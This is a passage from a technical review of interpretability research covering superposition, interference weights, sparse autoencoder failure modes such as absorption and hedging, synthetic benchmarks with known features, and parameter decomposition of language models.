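r′ = −⅓w + ⅔r + ⅓t

t′ = ⅓w + ⅓r + ⅔t

For a text about Wimbledon, w and t are 1 and r is 0, and the readings of 1, 0 and 1 match these values exactly. Each of the two words gets two thirds of its reading from itself and one third from the other, which Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference. In the original toy model, the directions form an evenly spaced triangle and every pair has an overlap of −½, so the same text would give readings of ½, 0 and ½.

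The arrangement works without a ReLU because the words always appear in the same combinations. If "Wimbledon" appeared alone, its reading would fall to ⅔ and "tennis" would get a false reading of ⅓. A ReLU with a negative bias could remove the false reading. The direction vectors are also shorter than the triangle's, so weight decay favours them.

Prieto and colleagues found both effects in the trained networks. The word "Beatles" is too rare to get much space of its own, and the network hardly reconstructed it when it was the only word in the input. The network did much better on real texts, and the surrounding words improved the reading for "Beatles" in 81 per cent of held-out texts containing the word. When similar words occurred without "Beatles", the ReLU and negative bias suppressed the false reading.

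This produces shapes unlike those of the original toy model. In a network with 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when the researchers added weight decay. The months lay on a circle, with "Christmas" near December, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August.

The older shapes still appear in some cases. When 12 artificial features had correlations that formed a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle if it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it stored them as opposite pairs, as the original toy model does with independent features. With 12, it gave each feature a direction at right angles to all the others.

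Researchers had already found clusters and circles in language models, and evenly spread directions don't account for them. Correlations between features do, but Prieto and colleagues proposed this explanation after the patterns were known, and their network only reconstructs its input. A circle can also come from a calculation, as in the modular addition network, where every pair of numbers occurs together equally often.

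These findings affect how researchers should interpret a dictionary of features. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions only because they rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, from features that share them because they are related, such as the days of the week. A sparse autoencoder returns a list of directions in both cases and does not show which overlaps reflect related features.

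### Interference weights

Overlap between features also makes it harder to read circuits directly from a model's weights. Researchers who knew every feature in two layers of a language model could multiply the weight matrices to find how strongly each feature in the first layer affects each feature in the second. But the result would include many connections that exist only because features overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections "interference weights" in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic.

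The researchers returned to the original toy model and treated it as a very simple circuit that copies each feature to the output. The connection from feature j to feature i is the overlap Wᵢ · Wⱼ. With 100 features there are 10,000 connections, but the task needs only the 100 that link a feature to itself. The researchers estimated how much each connection contributes by removing it and measuring the change in loss.

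Two such networks trained from different random starts both had clearly positive useful connections, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic's researchers had seen the same pattern in 2023 in the connections between a one-layer language model's features and its output tokens. The resemblance suggests, but doesn't prove, that language models have interference weights too.

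In this first toy, the useful connections are mostly the large ones, so one could ignore the rest. But in the one-layer language model, the base64 feature's useful connections overlapped in size with what seemed to be interference. Olah and colleagues reproduced this problem with a harder task, in which a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions computes ReLU(Ax + v) for a random matrix A instead of copying its input. But they couldn't find a version that still showed every aspect of the language model's pattern once training had fully converged.

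Removing connections one at a time isn't practical in a large model. A dictionary of ten million features has 100 trillion possible connections between two layers, and the researchers worry that they will eventually need billions of features. They tried measures that take less computation, such as a connection's size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. In the toy model, these measures were much better at keeping the connections that matter most to the loss than at finding every useful one.

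Circuit tracing mostly avoids the problem of interference weights by explaining one prompt at a time, and Olah and colleagues say this was their main reason for developing it. A description of a model's general behavior would have to deal with these weights. The researchers think ignoring them is probably safe when looking for misaligned goals, but they aren't fully convinced, and they ask readers to take the whole note about as seriously as remarks at a lab meeting.

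Constructive interference makes the sorting harder. In the tennis example, the connection from "tennis" to "Wimbledon" comes from an overlap between two different features, so it looks like interference, but removing it would lower a correct reading from 1 to ⅔. The note's main experiments use uncorrelated features, where this can't happen.

### The forecast of 2022

Elhage and colleagues said which properties of their toy model they most expected to find in real networks. The evidence from language models fits their ranking fairly well.

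| Property | Expectation in 2022 | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Likely | Good, from sparse probes and from sparse autoencoders, though nobody has a full count of features |
| Clean and polysemantic neurons together | Likely | Good in the Pythia models, but no neuron has a proven single meaning |
| A link to adversarial examples | Possible | Mostly untested, with better evidence from toy and image models |
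| Regular geometric shapes | Doubtful | Clusters and circles instead, which correlated features can explain |
| Sudden jumps during training | Doubtful | Open |

Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which Stevinson and colleagues tested small classifiers with adversarial examples. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the classes' directions were at right angles and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In image-recognition transformers, the attacks matched the pattern of interference more closely as the researchers narrowed the layer before the output. Gorton and Lewis found fewer features per dimension in toy models trained to resist attacks, but Bereska and colleagues, who counted features differently, found that such training can increase the number.

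The 2022 paper also predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each token. If idle neurons require no computation, these models can give more features a neuron of their own. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

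## Using models with known answers to test interpretability tools

Researchers can also use toy models to test interpretability tools. If they chose a network's features themselves, or have already worked out its mechanism, they can run a tool on the network and compare the result with the known answer. Sparse autoencoders first passed such a test in 2022, on 512 invented features.

Passing a test on a toy model shows only that a tool works when its assumptions hold, and a language model may contain structure that nobody has thought to put in a toy. Failures are more informative, because a tool that can't find linear features in data containing nothing else is unlikely to find them in a language model, unless the toy problem is harder than the real one.

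### Splitting, absorption and hedging

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones. Researchers discovered this failure in a one-layer language model. Two other failures are easiest to understand with a pair of invented features, one of which implies the other.

Suppose a layer stores "dog" in the direction (1, 0) and "golden retriever" in the direction (0, 1). Every text about a golden retriever is also about a dog, so it produces the activation (1, 1), while a text about any other dog produces (1, 0). We can compare the true dictionary with one whose second entry is (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two features.

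| Text | Activation | Strengths in the true dictionary | Strengths in the other dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dog | (1, 0) | 1 and 0, penalty λ | 1 and 0, penalty λ |
| Golden retriever | (1, 1) | 1 and 1, penalty 2λ | 0 and 1.41, penalty 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly, so only the L1 penalty separates them, and it is lower for the wrong one. An encoder can produce the required strengths with ReLU(h₁ − h₂) for the first entry and ReLU(1.41h₂) for the second. The first entry then looks like a feature for dogs but is inactive on golden retrievers, so anyone using it to find texts about dogs would miss those about golden retrievers. Researchers call this absorption, because the entry for the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. It depends on "golden retriever" never occurring without "dog". If it could, the activation would be (0,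 1), and the second dictionary could reconstruct it only with a negative strength, which ReLU rules out.

Hedging happens when a dictionary has too few entries. For example, a dictionary might have only one entry for the same two features. If penalties and biases are ignored and a fifth of the dog texts are about golden retrievers, an entry pointing exactly along "dog" has an average squared error of 0.2 on these texts. Tilting it 13 degrees towards "golden retriever" lowers the error to 0.15, but the entry no longer matches either feature. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) points out that dictionaries for language models always have fewer entries than the unknown number of true features, so minimizing squared error always favors mixing features.

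### Benchmarks with thousands of known features

SynthSAEBench combines these complications in a standard test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Two thirds of the features are arranged in trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Some features are much more common than others, and many are correlated. About 34 are active at a time. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 entries, which makes hedging likely.

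Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each dictionary entry as a detector for the true feature it most resembles. They score it by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it detects, and has a maximum of 1. The best design they tried, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reached about 0.88. Its training requires the first entries in the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest, which encourages them to represent general features. Ordinary linear probes averaged 0.97. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on the correct labels, but their score shows that the activations contained enough information to detect the features more accurately than the autoencoder did.

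How well an autoencoder reconstructed the activations was a poor guide to how well it recovered the true features. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their active entries one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over, had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these autoencoders' reconstruction improved and their match to the true features got worse, apparently because they exploit the overlap between directions. Researchers could not have established this on a language model, because its true features are unknown.

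In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

| Design | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, some much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7 to 9% |

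With unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, although three of them missed more than nine tenths of the features. The features they did find were almost all common.

This test may be harder than the problem in a language model. The compressed-sensing formula k log(n/k) estimates, up to a constant factor, how many dimensions are needed to recover k active features out of n. It gives about 101 for this test, which has 20 active features out of 3,200 and 100 dimensions. It gives about 210 for SynthSAEBench, which has 768 dimensions. TopK's near-perfect score shows that the problem is solvable when all features are equally common, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the other designs' lower scores. But those scores are weak evidence of how many features the designs would miss in an easier setting.

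Even when the answers are known, which design ranks best depends a lot on the settings and the score. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because they used their own settings and a different score.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses known answers to test the benchmarks themselves. It includes 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench and three deliberately damaged ones, two with random weights and one with a shuffled decoder. It also includes an oracle, which has the true directions and returns the true strengths of the first 4,096 features. A benchmark that doesn't score the oracle well above the damaged autoencoders isn't measuring whether an autoencoder has learned the correct features.

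Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and their training rather than the linear representation hypothesis. Their results show that the autoencoders fall short even when the hypothesis holds, but in a language model the hypothesis could also be wrong. They acknowledge that they don't know how to set the number, correlations and hierarchy of features to match a real network.

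### The right outputs by a different mechanism

Even if the sparse replacement network used in circuit tracing imitated a model's outputs perfectly, it might not work the way the model does. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers built a toy model of this problem, in which a replacement network gives the right outputs by a different mechanism.

A case with two inputs is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose the original network has two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), and passes each value to its own output. In the training data, x and y are always 0 or 1. The replacement has three units:

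- ReLU(x − y), which adds to the first output.
- ReLU(y − x), which adds to the second output.
- ReLU(x + y − 1), which adds to both.

The replacement gives the right outputs for all four possible inputs. It is also sparser, because (1, 1) activates only one of its units but both of the original neurons. From the replacement, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the original has a detector for x and y occurring together, when neither original neuron depends on both. The two models differ on an input of (0.5, 0.5), for which the original outputs (0.5, 0.5) and the replacement outputs (0, 0).

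As in absorption, the training objective rewards using fewer units whether or not the original network computes that way. Researchers can't detect the problem by comparing outputs on the training data, so they have to change the inputs or the parts and check that both networks respond alike.

### Taking apart the weights

Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid unfaithful replacements by dividing up the network's own weights. Recent versions split each weight matrix into simple components that have to add up to the original matrix. Each component measures the input along one direction and writes the result along another. A second network learns to predict which components matter for each input.

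Researchers developed the method on toy models with known mechanisms. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied it to a two-layer, attention-only transformer trained to continue a repeated token, a task that requires an induction head. The decomposition recovered the expected two steps. Five of the six matrices they examined needed only one component each. The sixth, which carries the identity of the token to be copied, needed 11 to distinguish 128 tokens.

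They then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, which stated that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing a component that was active on "Woods" in the first MLP layer made the model much less likely to answer "golf" and had little effect on the Bryant fact. The model still named Woods when asked for the most famous golfer. The intervention was precise, but a decomposition based on two sentences covers very little of what the network does.

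*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) presented the first decomposition of a whole language model. Removing any combination of the components it counts as unimportant, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. Suppose one component adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit, so both count as important. During training, the researchers removed components at random and also searched for the most damaging combinations to remove.

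This rule also discourages feature splitting. If a decomposition divides one mechanism into many narrow copies and marks only one as important for each input, it breaks the rule, because switching on the other copies makes the combined effect far too large and changes the output. When the researchers varied the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders they trained for comparison, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

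On average, about 205 components mattered at each token. Keeping only those raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The damaging combinations mentioned earlier are a more serious problem. The researchers measured how far these moved the predictions using KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is 0 if the two sets are identical. A 20-step search for such combinations raised the divergence to 0.83, and a 160-step search raised it to 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but this leaves it unclear how much resistance is enough.

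In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) have since decomposed weights from larger models, including all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and one matrix each from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They tied each component to a feature in the residual stream and trained the components to reproduce their own matrix's output rather than the model's final predictions. To measure interpretability, they gave a language model four text examples that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out, which random guessing would get right 20 per cent of the time.

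| One matrix from | Cao and colleagues | A transcoder | Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 60% | 22% |

But the new method, which scales best, leaves out the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination. That requirement is the main protection against a decomposition that produces the right outputs in the wrong way. Cao and colleagues found that it had mixed or harmful effects on their scores, but those scores cover interpretability and editing, not faithfulness under such removals.

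GPT-2 small allows a partial check because researchers already know its circuit for indirect object identification. The method was not trained on that circuit, but it found components that match several of the circuit's steps. Removing one pair of these components from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern expected from the known circuit. A circuit mapped in a real model can therefore also serve as a test, although researchers can be less certain of it than of a mechanism they built themselves.

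### A toy that did something else

The designers of a toy model can be wrong about its mechanism. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tested parameter decomposition on a "compressed computation" model, the network described earlier that applies ReLU to 100 features with 50 neurons. Its average squared error per active feature was below 0.083, the error from handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest. They already suspected that the network might not be computing in superposition, because its solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than superposition should.

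Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The original network first embeds the features x in 1,000 dimensions with a random matrix E, and reads them back with Eᵀ at the end. Its target is ReLU(x) + x, and the residual connection is supposed to supply the x. But random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03, so what it really supplies is

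EᵀEx = x − Mx

where the matrix M contains the overlaps. The neurons therefore have to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, which mixes other features into the target for each one.

The advantage disappears without M, and two further experiments confirm that this accident explains the good score. A network trained with M lost its advantage as soon as training continued without M. The loss also improved steadily as the size of the entries in M increased from zero to about 0.03. Bhagat and colleagues still couldn't fully reverse-engineer the network.

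The corrected version, without the residual connection and with a fourth-power error, does seem to compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found that each feature's small set of neurons acts as a codeword. When they moved the activation values for one feature onto the neurons of another with an equally long codeword, the network's strongest output was the second feature every time. Given the codewords, a description with three numbers produces a loss 13 per cent above the trained network's. They plan to use this network to test parameter decomposition, and they now have a mechanism to compare the results with.

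### What invented features could not reveal

In a synthetic test, the invented features are the only structure in the data, whereas text has a lot of structure before any network processes it. This may be why Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found similar interpretability scores for trained and random transformers. Scores were far lower in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, which left no consistent relation to the text that the autoencoder could find.

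The scores didn't capture a difference between the trained and random models. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models, features at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. The result therefore doesn't show that autoencoders find the same things in both.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In another version, the decoder kept its random starting values, and they trained only the encoder and biases. They trained both versions on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

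The soft-frozen version performed almost as well as the ordinarily trained one. For one design, it explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary training. For another, it scored 0.88 rather than 0.90 on automated interpretability and did at least as well at editing facts, such as changing the country associated with Paris without affecting its language. The completely frozen decoder was clearly worse at editing and at reconstruction, where it explained 58 per cent of the variance. But when the researchers selected the single entry that best identified a concept, such as a text's language or topic, the frozen and trained versions both scored 0.70. Among 73,728 entries, some will fit a concept by chance.

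The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given feature will typically be about 85 degrees away. Turning it 37 degrees toward the feature could raise their cosine similarity from about 0.09 to 0.67. A soft-frozen dictionary can learn a lot about the true features, so the completely frozen one is the better test of what random directions can achieve.

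In 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported another weakness, that classifiers built on autoencoders performed worse than ordinary probes on practical tasks. SynthSAEBench reproduced a gap between autoencoders and probes using known features, but only after researchers had seen it in language models. The early toy tests measured whether a dictionary contained the right directions but did not compare its usefulness with that of a simpler method.

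Supporters of sparse autoencoders can reply that a probe requires someone to name the concept first, which is why Google DeepMind's team still values autoencoders for exploration. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the failures as problems for better designs to solve. These replies are reasonable, but none of them justifies inferring that a dictionary is correct from its high interpretability score.

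### A procedure for a fair test

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training restricted baselines under identical conditions, repeating the comparison with several random seeds, and judging each score separately. Their recommendations and the lessons of the other studies suggest the following procedure.

1. State what the tool should find and which result would count as failure. Finding features, explaining a computation and being useful in practice need different tests.
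2. Choose a toy that contains the structure in question, and confirm by intervention that it works as intended.
3. Score a perfect answer and a deliberately damaged one. If the score can't tell them apart, choose another.
4. Vary the number of features, their frequencies and their correlations, including cases where one feature implies another. Tune every competing method with equal care.
5. On the language model, repeat the analysis with random weights in the model and then with frozen random parts in the tool.
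6. Compare the tool with the simplest method that could do the same job, such as a linear probe if labels are available, on data that neither has seen.
7. Predict the effect of changing the parts the tool identifies, then make the change. Also remove the parts it considers unimportant, both at random and in the most damaging combinations a search can find.
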